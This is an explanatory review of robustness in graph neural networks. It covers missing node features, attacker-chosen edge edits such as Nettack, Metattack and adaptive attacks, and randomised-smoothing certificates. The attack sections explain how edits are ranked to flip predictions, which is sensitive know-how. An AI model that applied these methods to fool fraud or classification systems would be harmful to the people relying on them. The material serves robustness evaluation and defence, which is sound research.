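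Zero-filling does remarkably well with 99% of entries missing, probably because zero is the correct value for 98.7% of them. FP scores 0.066, which a model would also get by putting every document in the same class, if that class held 30% of the documents.

Masking whole nodes hurts models more than masking the same share of single entries, except for FP at 99%. Most models look robust on Cora, but a few fail earlier than the rest. For example, GCNmf, which models the features as a mixture of Gaussian distributions, falls to 0.476 with 90% of single entries missing.

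### The information-loss bound

Ferrini and colleagues also prove a theorem about sparse features. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the mutual information between features and labels when entries go missing. If all features are 0 or 1, and each entry goes missing independently with probability $\mu$, then

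$$-nd\,\mu\,h(s)\le\Delta\le0,\qquad h(s)=-s\ln s-(1-s)\ln(1-s)$$

Here $n$ is the number of nodes, $d$ the number of features and $s$ the expected share of zeros. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits).

The proof uses the fact that masking cannot destroy more information about the labels than it destroys about the features. If an entry is 1 with probability $\pi$, hiding it with probability $\mu$ destroys at most $\mu\,h(\pi)$ nats. Summing over all $nd$ entries gives the bound, since the concavity of $h$ makes the sum largest when every entry has the same probability. The function $h$ peaks at 0.69 when half the entries are zeros and falls towards 0 as the share of zeros approaches 1, so sparser data have a smaller maximum loss.

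The paper does not work this out for Cora, but the calculation is short. With $s=0.9873$, $h(s)$ is about 0.068. At 50% masking the largest possible loss is

$$2708\times1433\times0.5\times0.068\approx132{,}000\ \text{nats}$$

Cora has 2,708 labels from seven classes, which can contain at most $2708\ln7\approx5{,}270$ nats of information. The bound allows a loss 25 times larger than this maximum, so it rules out nothing. It only constrains the loss when less than about 2% of entries are missing. The evidence that masking does little harm on Cora comes entirely from the experiments.

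Ferrini and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose in general. It counts the uncertainty about every hidden word, including words that don't help identify the class. The uncertainty about a document's words can be nearly 100 nats, while the uncertainty about its label is at most 1.95 nats.

This points to redundancy as a better explanation than sparsity, and another of their experiments is consistent with that. On AIR, a dataset of air-quality stations with seven measurements each, they trained an autoencoder (a network that learns to encode its input and reconstruct it from the encoding) to turn the seven measurements into 256 numbers. With 70% of these numbers missing, the F1 score fell only from 0.922 to 0.896, whereas with just 20% of the original measurements missing, it fell from 0.930 to 0.859. The 256 numbers are computed from the original seven, so they add redundancy but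 no new information. GRL-Safety's 768-number text embeddings may protect models from noise in a similar way, though this experiment tested only masking.

### How values go missing

Most tests remove features purely by chance, while in real data there is often a reason for a gap. Statisticians distinguish three cases, following work by Donald Rubin in 1976:

| Case | What the chance of a gap depends on | Example |
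| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing completely at random (MCAR) | nothing in the data | a radio fault loses one sensor reading in ten |
| Missing at random (MAR) | only values that are on record | a clinic scans only patients over 65, and records everyone's age |
| Missing not at random (MNAR) | the missing value itself | heavy patients decline to state their weight |

The difference determines whether a model needs the pattern of gaps. Ferrini and colleagues prove that the pattern adds no information about the label beyond the recorded values if two conditions hold: values are missing at random, and, given the features, gaps are equally likely whatever the label. A model can then estimate the missing values and ignore the pattern. In the weight example the pattern matters, because a missing weight suggests that the patient is heavy.

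They test five mechanisms. Three are MCAR: masking single entries uniformly, masking whole nodes, and masking the most informative features more often than the others. The other two are MNAR. One is more likely to mask high values, and the other is more likely to mask values that help identify a node's class, as when heart patients avoid saying that they smoke. None of the five is MAR without also being MCAR, so they don't test the clinic example.

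The mechanism that targets informative features may not work as described. On AIR, seven of the ten methods score exactly the same with 10% of values missing as with 20%. Removing whole columns would produce this, because 10% and 20% of AIR's seven columns both round to one, but it would be very unlikely if entries were masked independently.

### Four datasets with dense features

To replace the citation networks, Ferrini and colleagues propose four datasets with few features and few zeros:

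- SYNTHETIC has 1,000 nodes with five Gaussian features. A fixed two-layer GCN assigns the labels, so a GNN can in principle get nearly all of them right.
- AIR has 430 air-quality stations, and the task is to predict whether fine-particle pollution is low, medium or high.
- ELECTRIC has 2,000 junctions in a model of the Texas power grid, with five features each. The label is the voltage class.
- TADPOLE has 555 patients with 15 clinical and imaging measurements. The label is healthy, mildly impaired or Alzheimer's disease.

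These are the F1 scores of a GNN that fills each gap with the average of its feature, when single entries go missing uniformly:

| Dataset | 0% missing | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cora | 0.873 | 0.876 | 0.867 | 0.854 |
| SYNTHETIC | 0.982 | 0.902 | 0.745 | 0.638 |
| AIR | 0.922 | 0.891 | 0.805 | 0.677 |
| ELECTRIC | 0.929 | 0.864 | 0.693 | 0.522 |
| TADPOLE | 0.832 | 0.832 | 0.830 | 0.728 |

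Removing 10% of the feature values lowers performance by 8 points on SYNTHETIC, while removing 80% lowers it by 2 points on Cora. This is strong evidence that a model's apparent robustness depends on the dataset.

TADPOLE resembles Cora more than it resembles the other three, perhaps because of how Ferrini and colleagues built its graph. The original data contain no edges, so they linked patients with similar values on the most informative measurements. Masking a measurement removes it from $X$, but the edges still contain some information about it.

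The datasets are also small, with at most 2,000 nodes, but the researchers repeated the uniform test on a synthetic graph with 50,000 nodes, and scores fell in the same way.

### Telling the model what is missing

A zero in $X$ can mean that the value is zero or that nobody knows it. GNNmim, the baseline that Ferrini and colleagues propose, removes this ambiguity by appending the mask to the features. A patient aged 70 with a blood pressure of 120 and an unknown weight would normally have the row $(70, 120, 0)$ after zero-filling. With the mask the row becomes

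$$(70,\ 120,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0,\ 1)$$

where the final 1 marks the weight as missing. An ordinary GNN then trains on these longer rows. It can learn to disregard the false zero, and also to treat the gap as evidence.

The main comparison uses the area under the curve of F1 against the missing rate, which rewards methods that do well at all rates. Averaging the published values over the five mechanisms gives:

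| Method | SYNTHETIC | AIR | ELECTRIC | TADPOLE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GNNmim | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Zero-filling without the mask | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| PCFI | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| GCNmf | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| FairAC | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| GOODIE | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

PCFI refines feature propagation by giving less weight to an estimate the further its node is from one with a known value. FairAC fills in a node's missing features from its neighbours and learns how much weight to give each neighbour. GOODIE spreads known labels, as well as features, along the edges.

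GNNmim has the best overall average and is simpler than the specialised methods. Zero-filling is the fairest control because it differs from GNNmim only in lacking the mask. The mask adds 0.17 on ELECTRIC, 0.05 on AIR, 0.03 on SYNTHETIC and nothing on TADPOLE.

Much of GNNmim's advantage probably comes from letting the model disregard false zeros. It was designed to need no assumption about why values are missing, but it is less clear that this explains its advantage. If this were the main benefit, the mask should help most under the MNAR mechanisms. However, its average gain over zero-filling is 0.05 both under those mechanisms and when entries or whole nodes are removed at random. The largest gain, almost 0.10, comes under the mechanism that targets informative features, which is meant to be MCAR.

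A comparison with MICE, a standard statistical method that repeatedly predicts each feature from the others, raises the same doubt. With half the values missing under the class-dependent MNAR mechanism, GNNmim scores 0.850 on ELECTRIC and a GNN with MICE scores 0.561. Ferrini and colleagues attribute the gap to MICE's assumption that values are missing at random, but filling the gaps with averages doesn't account for MNAR either and scores 0.748.

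The experiments also test whether the edges matter. At the same setting on ELECTRIC, XGBoost, a decision-tree method that ignores the graph, scores 0.627. On TADPOLE with 90% missing, GNNmim scores 0.803, while a plain neural network with the same mask scores 0.435. A node's neighbours evidently make up for many of its own missing values.

### Where specialised methods still win

FairAC and GCNmf do better than GNNmim on ELECTRIC. With half the entries missing uniformly, FairAC scores 0.922, GCNmf 0.864 and GNNmim 0.804. When whole nodes are missing, FairAC scores 0.926 and GNNmim 0.810, so the gap between them is about the same.

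This lead may be smaller than it appears. When the informative features are removed first and half the values are missing, FairAC and GCNmf both score exactly 0.630 on ELECTRIC, while FP, PCFI and filling with averages all score exactly 0.260. If 63% of nodes belong to one class, a model that assigns every node to that class gets an accuracy of 0.63 and a macro-F1 of about 0.26. Some of the scores may therefore be accuracies, which would inflate the lead of FairAC and GCNmf.

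GOODIE scores highest on SYNTHETIC both when entries are missing uniformly and when the informative features are removed first. With 90% of entries missing uniformly, it scores 0.776 and GNNmim scores 0.590. GOODIE uses known labels, so it depends less on the features, which helps only when few features remain. On the complete data it scores 0.812, compared with 0.983 for GNNmim.

### When the gaps change between training and test

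Suppose a hospital trains a model on old questionnaires, in which patients left embarrassing questions blank, and then applies it to automatic measurements. Values are now missing for different reasons, even if the patients are the same. A model that learned from the mask, which records which values are missing, could lose the most accuracy because the old pattern may no longer be informative.

Ferrini and colleagues simulate this by training with half the values missing under an MNAR mechanism and testing with 0%, 25% or 50% missing uniformly. GNNmim is best or tied for best in 12 of the 24 combinations of dataset, mechanism and test rate. It is weakest on TADPOLE after training with class-dependent gaps, where it scores 0.74 at a test rate of 50%, compared with 0.82 for FP.

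Predictions can get worse when fewer test values are missing. After training on ELECTRIC with mostly high values missing, PCFI scores 0.75 with half the test values missing and 0.69 with none missing. On AIR, GSPN, which models the distribution of the features explicitly, drops from 0.55 to 0.33. This may be because complete test data contain many high values, which were rare among the values available in training.

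The reverse experiment uses uniform gaps in training and MNAR gaps or none in testing. GNNmim does badly here on ELECTRIC. With complete test data it scores 0.63 in one set of runs and 0.72 in another, while GCNmf scores 0.91 and 0.90. Even zero-filling without the mask does better than GNNmim, at 0.73 and 0.74. With half the entries missing in training, only one node in 32 has all five of its features, so masks without gaps are rare in the training data. The two sets of GNNmim runs should have had the same conditions, so the difference of 0.09 gives an idea of how noisy these scores are.

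### Naturally missing values

In all these tests the researchers made the gaps themselves. RelBench, a collection of large graphs built from relational databases, already has gaps, and nobody knows the mechanism behind them. Its graphs have several types of node and change over time, which the specialised methods can't handle. Ferrini and colleagues therefore compare only two versions of RDL, the standard GNN for RelBench. One fills gaps with averages, and the other is the same model with the mask appended.

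| Database and task | Values missing | Measure | Averages only | With mask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Events: user attendance | 12.23% | error | 0.2628 | 0.2553 |
| Clinical trials: adverse events | 23.90% | error | 43.53 | 43.11 |
| Clinical trials: site success | 23.90% | error | 0.4235 | 0.3746 |
| Formula 1: top-three drivers | 9.42% | AUROC | 0.755 | 0.768 |
| Research papers: author publications | 0.07% | error | 0.5033 | 0.5051 |

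The error is the mean absolute error, so lower is better. The mask helps on all four tasks with a substantial share of missing values. On the papers database, which is nearly complete and serves as a control, it makes no real difference.

The improvement is large only for site success, where the error falls by 12%. For adverse events it falls by 1%, which is about the size of the variation between the three runs. The mask adds little running time. On the events database, which has 41 million rows, a run takes 1,526 seconds with the mask and 1,512 without it. The mask is therefore a sensible default for real data with unexplained gaps, though RelBench does not compare it with FairAC or GCNmf.

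## Worst-case edits chosen by an attacker

A fraudster who can't rewire a payment network at will can still make a few payments to carefully chosen honest accounts. Attack-based tests simulate this by searching for the edits that most increase the model's error, within a set limit on how much of the graph can be changed. Because the search can miss damaging edits, the measured error rate is a lower bound on the worst case.

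### The attack as an optimisation problem

In a *targeted* attack, the attacker wants the model to misclassify one chosen node $v$. Let $g_c(v;G)$ be the model's score for class $c$ and $y$ the correct class. The margin is

$$M_v(G)=g_y(v;G)-\max_{c\neq y}g_c(v;G)$$

and it is positive when the model classifies $v$ correctly. The attacker looks for the graph $G'$ that minimises $M_v(G')$ while differing from $G$ by at most $\Delta$ edits, and succeeds if the margin falls below zero.

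A *global* attack uses one set of edits to cause as many errors as possible across all test nodes. It measures damage to the whole system, while a targeted attack measures the robustness of individual predictions.

Poisoning makes the problem harder, because every edit also changes the weights the model will learn:

$$\max_{G'}\;L_{\text{test}}\big(\theta^*(G'),G'\big)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta^*(G')=\arg\min_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta,G')$$

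Here $L$ is the loss, a measure of error, and $\theta^*(G')$ are the weights learned from the edited graph. To evaluate one candidate edit exactly, the attacker would have to train a model on the graph with that edit.

The result also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and the labels, and a black-box attacker has neither. A gray-box attacker has the training data and labels but not the model. According to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), gray-box attackers usually train a surrogate model, compute edits that fool it, and rely on the same edits fooling the real model, called the victim.

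### How a surrogate ranks edits

Many attacks use gradients to avoid trying every edit. They treat each entry $A_{uv}$ of the adjacency matrix as a number that can vary continuously, compute how fast the surrogate's loss changes with it, and give each possible flip the score

$$s_{uv}=(1-2A_{uv})\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{uv}}$$

The first factor is 1 for a missing edge, which the attacker could add, and −1 for an existing edge, which the attacker could delete. One gradient computation scores every pair of nodes.

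Suppose a surrogate model gives each document a score that is positive if its words are evidence for the target's true class and negative if they are evidence for a rival class. The target's margin is the average of its own score and its neighbours' scores. If the target scores +1 and its three neighbours score +2, +1 and −1, the margin is $(1+2+1-1)/4=0.75$.

| Edit | Change estimated from the gradient | Actual change | New margin |
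| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| add an edge to a document with −4 | −1.19 | −0.95 | −0.20 |
| delete the edge to the neighbour with +2 | −0.31 | −0.42 | 0.33 |
| delete the edge to the neighbour with −1 | +0.44 | +0.58 | 1.33 |

The gradient estimates are inaccurate because a gradient describes only small changes, and flipping an edge is a large one. But they rank the edits correctly, and the top-ranked edit changes the prediction.

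### From Nettack to adaptive attacks

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced Nettack, the best-known targeted attack. Its surrogate model is a two-layer GCN without the nonlinear function between the layers, which is simple enough for Nettack to calculate the effect of changing each candidate edge. Nettack makes the most damaging change, then repeats the process until it has used up its edit budget.

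Nettack also tries to keep its edits unnoticeable. *Community detection robustness of graph neural networks* (2025) describes how it uses a likelihood-ratio test to reject edits that would visibly change the degree distribution. Nettack adds a word to a document only if the word plausibly occurs alongside those already there. Zügner and colleagues found that editing edges moves the surrogate's loss more than editing features does, and that an attack needs fewer edits when it changes the target's own edges rather than those of other nodes. Indirect attacks can still work, so an attacker may be able to change the prediction for an account they don't control.

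*DeepInsight* (2021) found that Nettack tends to link the target to nodes of low degree in sparse networks such as Cora. One explanation is that a GCN gives less weight to neighbours of higher degree. If the target has three neighbours, a new neighbour that had one edge before the attack gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{5\cdot3}\approx0.26$, while one that had 100 edges gets only $1/\sqrt{5\cdot102}\approx0.04$.

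A method by Dai and colleagues, developed at the same time as Nettack, changes only edges and worked against both node and graph classification, according to the survey *Deep Learning on Graphs* (2018). Metattack, which followed soon after, poisons the training graph by treating the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter and optimising it by gradient descent. Researchers still use both Nettack and Metattack. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graph-aware Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) applies them to language models that take graphs as input, with a simplified GCN as the surrogate.

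The Graph Robustness Benchmark of 2021 was an early attempt to standardise these tests. It concentrated on global evasion attacks and left out targeted attacks, poisoning and the distinction between homophilous and heterophilous graphs.

Researchers had tested most of the proposed defences only against attacks designed for undefended models. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022) categorised 49 papers that propose a robust GNN and found that almost none used *adaptive* attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. For example, if a defence deletes edges between documents with few words in common, an adaptive attacker links the target only to documents that share many of its words but belong to another class.

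Mujkanovic and colleagues designed custom attacks for seven defences. All seven were less robust than reported, and some did worse than a GCN with no defence. This held for targeted and global attacks, and for evasion and poisoning.

### The 2026 re-evaluation

Ngo and colleagues addressed a different weakness of earlier work, that each paper tested its attack under its own conditions. Their May 2026 benchmark has 453,461 training runs on six datasets, all for node classification, so it doesn't test pooling layers. About 78% of the runs (354,501) were for choosing model settings, and the other 98,960 were for the attacks.

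They compare seven attacks, six of them published and one a simple baseline of their own. The times are for attacking 50 nodes of Pubmed with one edit each:

| Attack | How it chooses edits | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nettack | computes the surrogate's loss for each candidate edge | 424 |
| FGA | flips the edge with the largest gradient | 14 |
| PGD | optimises fractional edits to all pairs, then samples whole ones | 4,115 |
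| PR-BCD | does the same for random blocks of pairs | 174 |
| SGA | follows gradients in a small subgraph around the target | 18 |
| GOttack | considers only edges to nodes in certain structural positions | 154 |
| L¹D-RND (baseline) | adds or deletes an edge, depending on a coin toss | 2 |

Ngo and colleagues make five random splits of each dataset except the largest, with 10% of nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. On each split they choose the victim's settings by validation accuracy on clean data, as a practitioner would, and they also tune the surrogates. They then train the victim three times per split and attack 50 nodes each time with budgets of one to five edits, so each reported rate is based on 750 attacks.

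The 50 correctly classified targets are ten each with the highest degree, lowest degree, largest margin and smallest margin, plus ten chosen at random. Many earlier papers followed Nettack in using 40 targets: ten with large margins, ten with small margins and 20 chosen at random.

Four of the attacked models are undefended: GCN, GraphSAGE, GIN (which passes the combined states through a small neural network) and PNA (which combines several ways of aggregating neighbours). The other nine have defences. On Cora, a single edit per target makes the undefended GCN misclassify between 26% and 32% of the targets, depending on which published attack is used to select the edit. With five edits per target, most of these attacks raise the rate above 60%.

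### Well-connected nodes are hard to attack

Undefended models misclassify the ten highest-degree targets only 5% to 28% of the time, in poisoning attacks on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. A breakdown by exact degree, which averages Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD in evasion attacks, shows the same pattern:

| Degree of the target | Misclassified on Cora | Misclassified on Citeseer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 88% | 84% |
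| 3 | 79% | 71% |
| 5 | 61% | 47% |
| 8 | 50% | 26% |
| 10 | 31% | 35% |
| 12 | 47% | 19% |
| 14 | 6% | 0% |

The decline isn't smooth, but the rise at degree 12 may be noise, since the standard deviations at degrees 11 to 13 on Cora are above 40 points.

The averaging example above explains the general trend. One edge to a document with a value of −4 was enough to flip a target with three neighbours. If the target has 99 neighbours and the same margin of 0.75, the values of the target and its neighbours sum to 75, and the attacker needs 19 such edges. Five edits are therefore a severe attack on a document with two citations but a mild one on a document with 100.

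Taking degree into account when selecting target nodes lowers the measured misclassification rate by 9.8 points on average, and by 15 points on Pubmed. Ngo and colleagues go too far when they conclude from this that evaluations which ignore degree systematically overstate how fragile GNNs are. Their own selection makes the ten best-connected nodes a fifth of all targets, though these are about 0.5% of Cora's test nodes. A purely random sample would give a better estimate for the average node. Their results do show that a single misclassification rate depends heavily on the mix of targets, so researchers should report separate rates for well-connected and poorly connected nodes.

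### Tuning the victim changes the result

Many attack papers test on a victim model without tuning its settings. Ngo and colleagues measured the effect of this shortcut by repeating their experiments with untuned victims. The average absolute change in the misclassification rate was 5.2 points.

Some changes from tuning were much larger. When SGA poisons the training graph of a GIN, the tuned model's misclassification rate is 15.3 points higher than the untuned model's, averaged over all five budgets on Cora and Citeseer. When Nettack poisons a GraphSAGE model on Pubmed, tuning instead lowers the rate by 12.5 points on average.

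These effects are large compared with the differences between attacks. The six published attacks differ by at most 6 points when they make one edit against a GCN on Cora. A new attack could therefore appear to beat an older one only because its authors tested it on a different configuration of the same model.

### Rankings reverse under heterophily

Nettack is the strongest attack on the three homophilous citation networks, where it has the best average rank. On Squirrel and Chameleon, which are heterophilous networks of Wikipedia pages, it almost stops working. These are the misclassification rates of an undefended GCN after one edit per target, in percent:

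| Attack | Cora | Squirrel | Chameleon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 69.9 | 58.0 |
| Nettack | 29.6 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| PGD | 29.3 | 47.7 | 44.0 |
| GOttack | 28.5 | 13.3 | 23.5 |
| FGA | 27.9 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| SGA | 26.3 | 52.0 | 45.5 |
| L¹D-RND | 13.2 | 24.9 | 21.9 |

On the two heterophilous networks, Nettack comes last in 49 of the 50 combinations of undefended model, budget and type of attack in the published tables. FGA has the best average rank on these networks. The baseline ranks third, compared with last on the citation networks.

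Ngo and colleagues don't establish why Nettack fails. GOttack, which evaluates edges in much the same way but considers fewer of them, also does badly, so the cause may be something the two methods share. PR-BCD fools the GCN on Squirrel 70% of the time with a single edit, but someone who had tested only with Nettack would have concluded that the model was almost perfectly robust.

### A simple baseline against strong defences

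L¹D-RND uses no surrogate or gradients. It tosses a coin to decide whether to add or delete an edge at the target. To add one, it samples nodes at random and links the target to the one with the highest degree. To delete one, it samples the target's original neighbours and removes the edge to the one whose features, together with those of its own neighbours, have the largest total size.

This attack is the weakest of the seven against an undefended GCN on the citation networks, at every budget. This is expected because a GCN gives little weight to a neighbour with many edges. Against defended models, however, it achieves the highest misclassification rate in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. Each set of 45 covers three datasets, three defences and five budgets.

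However, the baseline comes last in every setting against the defences ElasticGNN, GCN-Jaccard and RobustGCN. Its most striking results are against GRAND, where it wins 13 of 15 evasion settings. GRAND hides random parts of the input during training and teaches the model to predict the same label each time. Ngo and colleagues suggest that some defences work against optimised edits but not against simpler ones. Alternatively, edits computed on a GCN surrogate may transfer poorly to GRAND.

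GRAND also shows why it is misleading to average over attacks. Ngo and colleagues describe it as consistently the second-best defence on the citation networks. The table compares the average over all seven attacks with the result of the strongest one, for two edits per target on Cora under evasion:

| Victim | Average of seven attacks | Strongest attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GCN, undefended | 44.9% | 53.9% (PR-BCD) |
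| RobustGCN | 46.5% | 58.0% (PR-BCD) |
| GRAND | 25.7% | 63.5% (L¹D-RND) |
| RUNG | 23.5% | 28.4% (Nettack) |
| GNNGuard | 12.2% | 13.3% (PR-BCD) |

GRAND is much more robust than an undefended GCN on average across attacks, but less robust against the strongest attack. The same happens on Citeseer (60.7% against 54.7%), but not on Pubmed, where GRAND is clearly better (39.1% against 55.7%). A worst-case test should use the strongest attack, since an attacker needs only one method that works. The comparison is not exact, because each victim model has its own set of 50 correctly classified targets.

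### When zero misclassification means nothing

GNNGuard has the lowest misclassification rates on the citation networks. It estimates how similar linked nodes are and gives little or no weight to edges between dissimilar nodes. This makes sense under homophily, where an attacker's edges usually join documents with little in common.

On Chameleon, GNNGuard's misclassification rate is zero for every attack at every budget. Linked pages in this dataset tend to be dissimilar, so GNNGuard deletes every edge and classifies each page by that page's features alone. Changes to the edges therefore can't affect the result.

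Such scores are easy to achieve because researchers target only nodes that the victim classified correctly before the attack. A model that assigns every node to the same class would also have a misclassification rate of zero, because its targets would all belong to that class and its predictions would never change. Readers therefore need accuracy on the clean graph to interpret the misclassification rate, but the results tables don't include it. A comparison with a model that ignores the edges would also help.

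Other low scores can also be hard to interpret, and Ngo and colleagues read some of theirs in two conflicting ways. RUNG is a defence that reduces the influence of neighbours with very different features. After a single edit under evasion, it misclassifies 18.6% of targets on the citation networks but only 1.5% on the heterophilous ones. They treat such low rates in one place as a sign that defences are more effective under heterophily, but elsewhere describe the same change as a decline in RUNG's performance. Either interpretation could be correct, and clean accuracies would help to decide between them.

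Other scores barely change with the number of edits. On Squirrel, GNNGuard misclassifies 35.73% of targets under four of the seven attacks, whether the budget is one edit or five and whether the attack is evasion or poisoning. Something other than the edits must cause most of these errors.

Retraining may have a similar effect. When Nettack attacks RUNG on Squirrel with one edit, the misclassification rate is 0.3% under evasion and 6.5% under poisoning, where the model is retrained on the edited graph. But with more edits, the poisoning rate stays between 6.5% and 6.9%. Retraining alone could explain this if it changed about 7% of the predictions, for instance among targets with small margins. Retraining on the *unedited* graph would show how much of the damage is due to poisoning.

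An attack can also have a success rate of zero because it is broken. Against NoisyGNN, which adds random noise inside the network, FGA and PGD both have a success rate of exactly zero on Pubmed at every edit budget, while Nettack succeeds 60.5% of the time with five edits. The zeros still count towards NoisyGNN's average and make the model look more robust.

### Most attacks don't scale

The largest dataset is ogbn-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 computer science papers. Ngo and colleagues gave each experiment up to 120 hours. On this dataset, only SGA, PR-BCD and the baseline finished, and only against GCN and GraphSAGE, with one data split instead of five.

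FGA and PGD run out of memory because they store a number for every pair of nodes. Those 28.7 billion numbers take up about 115 gigabytes at four bytes each, and the graphics cards had 44 gigabytes. Nettack fits in memory but takes about 21 minutes per target for a single edit, or more than 17 hours for 50 targets. SGA takes about half a minute for all 50 because it uses only the part of the graph around each target.

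SGA is also the most effective of the three. The GCN misclassifies 37% of the targets after one edit per target and 59% after five. That the other attacks did not finish is therefore not evidence that large graphs are safer.

### Should the attacker know the defence?

All the main results of the re-evaluation use attacks that ignore the defence. Ngo and colleagues explain that they want to simulate a setting in which neither side knows the other's model or strategy, and that they consider attacks built to defeat a particular defence outside their scope. This choice has some merit, because many real attackers would probably use existing tools. A fixed set of attacks also allows the same test for every defence, whereas the strength of a custom attack depends on its designer's skill.

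Keeping a defence secret doesn't make the model itself more robust. Once researchers publish the defence, an attacker can read the paper, train a copy and optimise edits against it. For this reason, Mujkanovic and colleagues call adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a specific defence, the gold standard. Their seven custom attacks show how much weaker tests can miss.

Ngo and colleagues ran one adaptive attack, in which PR-BCD optimised its edits directly against two defences, ElasticGNN and RobustGCN. They found only marginal differences from the version that used a GCN surrogate, but this is weak evidence that adaptation doesn't matter. On Cora under evasion, with two edits per target, RobustGCN misclassifies 49.3% of targets under the adaptive version and 58.0% under the surrogate version. An attacker who knows the defence can always use the surrogate's edits, so a well-designed adaptive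 attack should do at least as well. The lower rate suggests that the optimisation got stuck, and Mujkanovic and colleagues warn that adaptive attacks are tricky to design.

The objection is the stronger argument when someone claims that a defence works. Attacks that ignore the defence can prove that a model is vulnerable, as the baseline did with GRAND, but they can't prove that it is robust. GNNGuard's 13% error rate on Cora is a good result against seven particular attacks, but the rate could be much higher against an attacker who links targets only to similar-looking documents.

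Mujkanovic and colleagues propose first testing each model on the edited graphs from their adaptive attacks, which takes less work than designing a new attack for every model. Any robust model should pass this test, so a model that fails needs no further testing. If a model passes, it should then be tested with an attack designed for it. Even then, only a mathematical guarantee can rule out a damaging edit that nobody has found.

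## Mathematical guarantees against edits

A robustness certificate is a proof that no edit within a stated budget changes a model's prediction. A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is robust, as Nettack's failure on Squirrel showed. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) defines robustness in this sense for edge and feature edits together.

Attacks give an upper bound on the number of robust predictions, and certificates give a lower bound. If an attack flips 30 of 100 predictions and a certificate covers 50, then between 50 and 70 are robust and 20 are undecided. Exact methods leave none undecided, but they are slow. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) report in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* that exact certificates against evasion scale only to graphs about the size of Citeseer.

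### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is not exact, but it needs no analysis of the network's internals. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) adapted it to GNNs in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*. An ordinary GNN (the base model) classifies many randomly edited copies of the graph, and the majority class is the prediction. This majority vote is the smoothed model. A few edits to the original graph change the distribution of the copies only slightly, so they can shift only a limited share of the votes.

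The noise has to suit sparse graphs. In Cora-ML, a version of Cora with 2,810 documents and 7,981 edges, the average document has about six neighbours. Flipping each entry of the adjacency matrix with probability 0.01 would give each document about 28 false neighbours on average. Bojchevski and colleagues therefore use separate probabilities for deleting and adding edges, and keep the probability of adding edges very low or at zero.

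### The case of deletion-only noise

Suppose the noise only deletes edges, each independently with probability $q$, and the base model predicts class $c$ for at least a fraction $p$ of the noisy copies.

An attacker now adds $r$ edges. With probability $q^r$ the noise deletes all of them, and what remains has the same distribution as a noisy copy of the original graph, so $c$ still gets a share of at least $p$. In all other copies at least one false edge survives. Such copies never arise from the original graph, so the proof has to assume that $c$ loses every one of them. The prediction survives if

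$$p\,q^r>\tfrac12$$

If the attacker instead deletes $r$ edges, every noisy copy of the edited graph could also have come from the original graph, namely when the noise happened to delete the same $r$ edges. Those copies make up a share $q^r$ of the original vote. Class $c$ lost at most $1-p$ of that vote, and in the worst case all the losses fall within this share. The prediction survives if

$$\frac{p-1+q^r}{q^r}>\tfrac12$$

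With $p=0.95$ and $q=0.9$, six additions leave $c$ with at least $0.95\times0.9^6\approx0.505$ of the votes, and a seventh lowers the guarantee to 0.454. The guaranteed share is 0.543 after 21 deletions and 0.492 after 22. The certificate therefore covers 6 additions or 21 deletions.

Additions are harder because they create graphs on which the base model has not voted. Even a unanimous vote ($p=1$) allows only six additions, because the condition becomes $q^r>\tfrac12$. A more decisive vote helps a lot with deletions, where $p=0.99$ is enough for 37.

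The asymmetry matters less if the attacker edited the graph before anyone classified it. The observed graph then contains the false edges, and deleting them gives the clean graph. A guarantee for 21 deletions means that the clean graph would get the same prediction even if 21 of the observed edges are false. Bojchevski and colleagues consider this the useful direction because in many applications attackers can add edges more easily than remove them.

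More noise gives larger guarantees but destroys more of the graph. The table keeps $p$ at 0.95, although in practice it would usually fall as $q$ rises:

| $q$ | Additions certified | Deletions certified | Neighbours left per document in Cora-ML |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 21 | 0.6 |

At $q=0.9$ the base model classifies most documents almost entirely from their own words. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a neural network that ignores the edges, would be simpler, and no edge edit can affect its predictions. Smoothing would still certify an MLP against only six edge additions, because the proof uses only the model's votes.

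### Certified accuracy and its cost

The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test nodes that the model classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying the same way under any edit within the budget. At a budget of zero, it equals clean accuracy. The certified ratio doesn't require the classification to be correct, so a model that puts every node in the same class would have a ratio of 100%.

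Bojchevski and colleagues also report the largest budget they can certify, averaged over nodes. These are their results for a GCN when the attacker adds or deletes words in the documents' features:

| Chance of deleting a word | Chance of adding a word | Average deletions certified | Average additions certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 12.65 | 4.94 |
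| 0.8 | 0 | 18.66 | 2.14 |

The first row uses the same probability for both, as earlier methods did, and 0.1 was the highest value that kept accuracy reasonable. The last row is the deletion-only case, where the formula above allows at most three additions. These budgets are small. They cover the whole graph, so 18 deletions is the total for all 2,810 documents in Cora-ML, which average about 51 words each.

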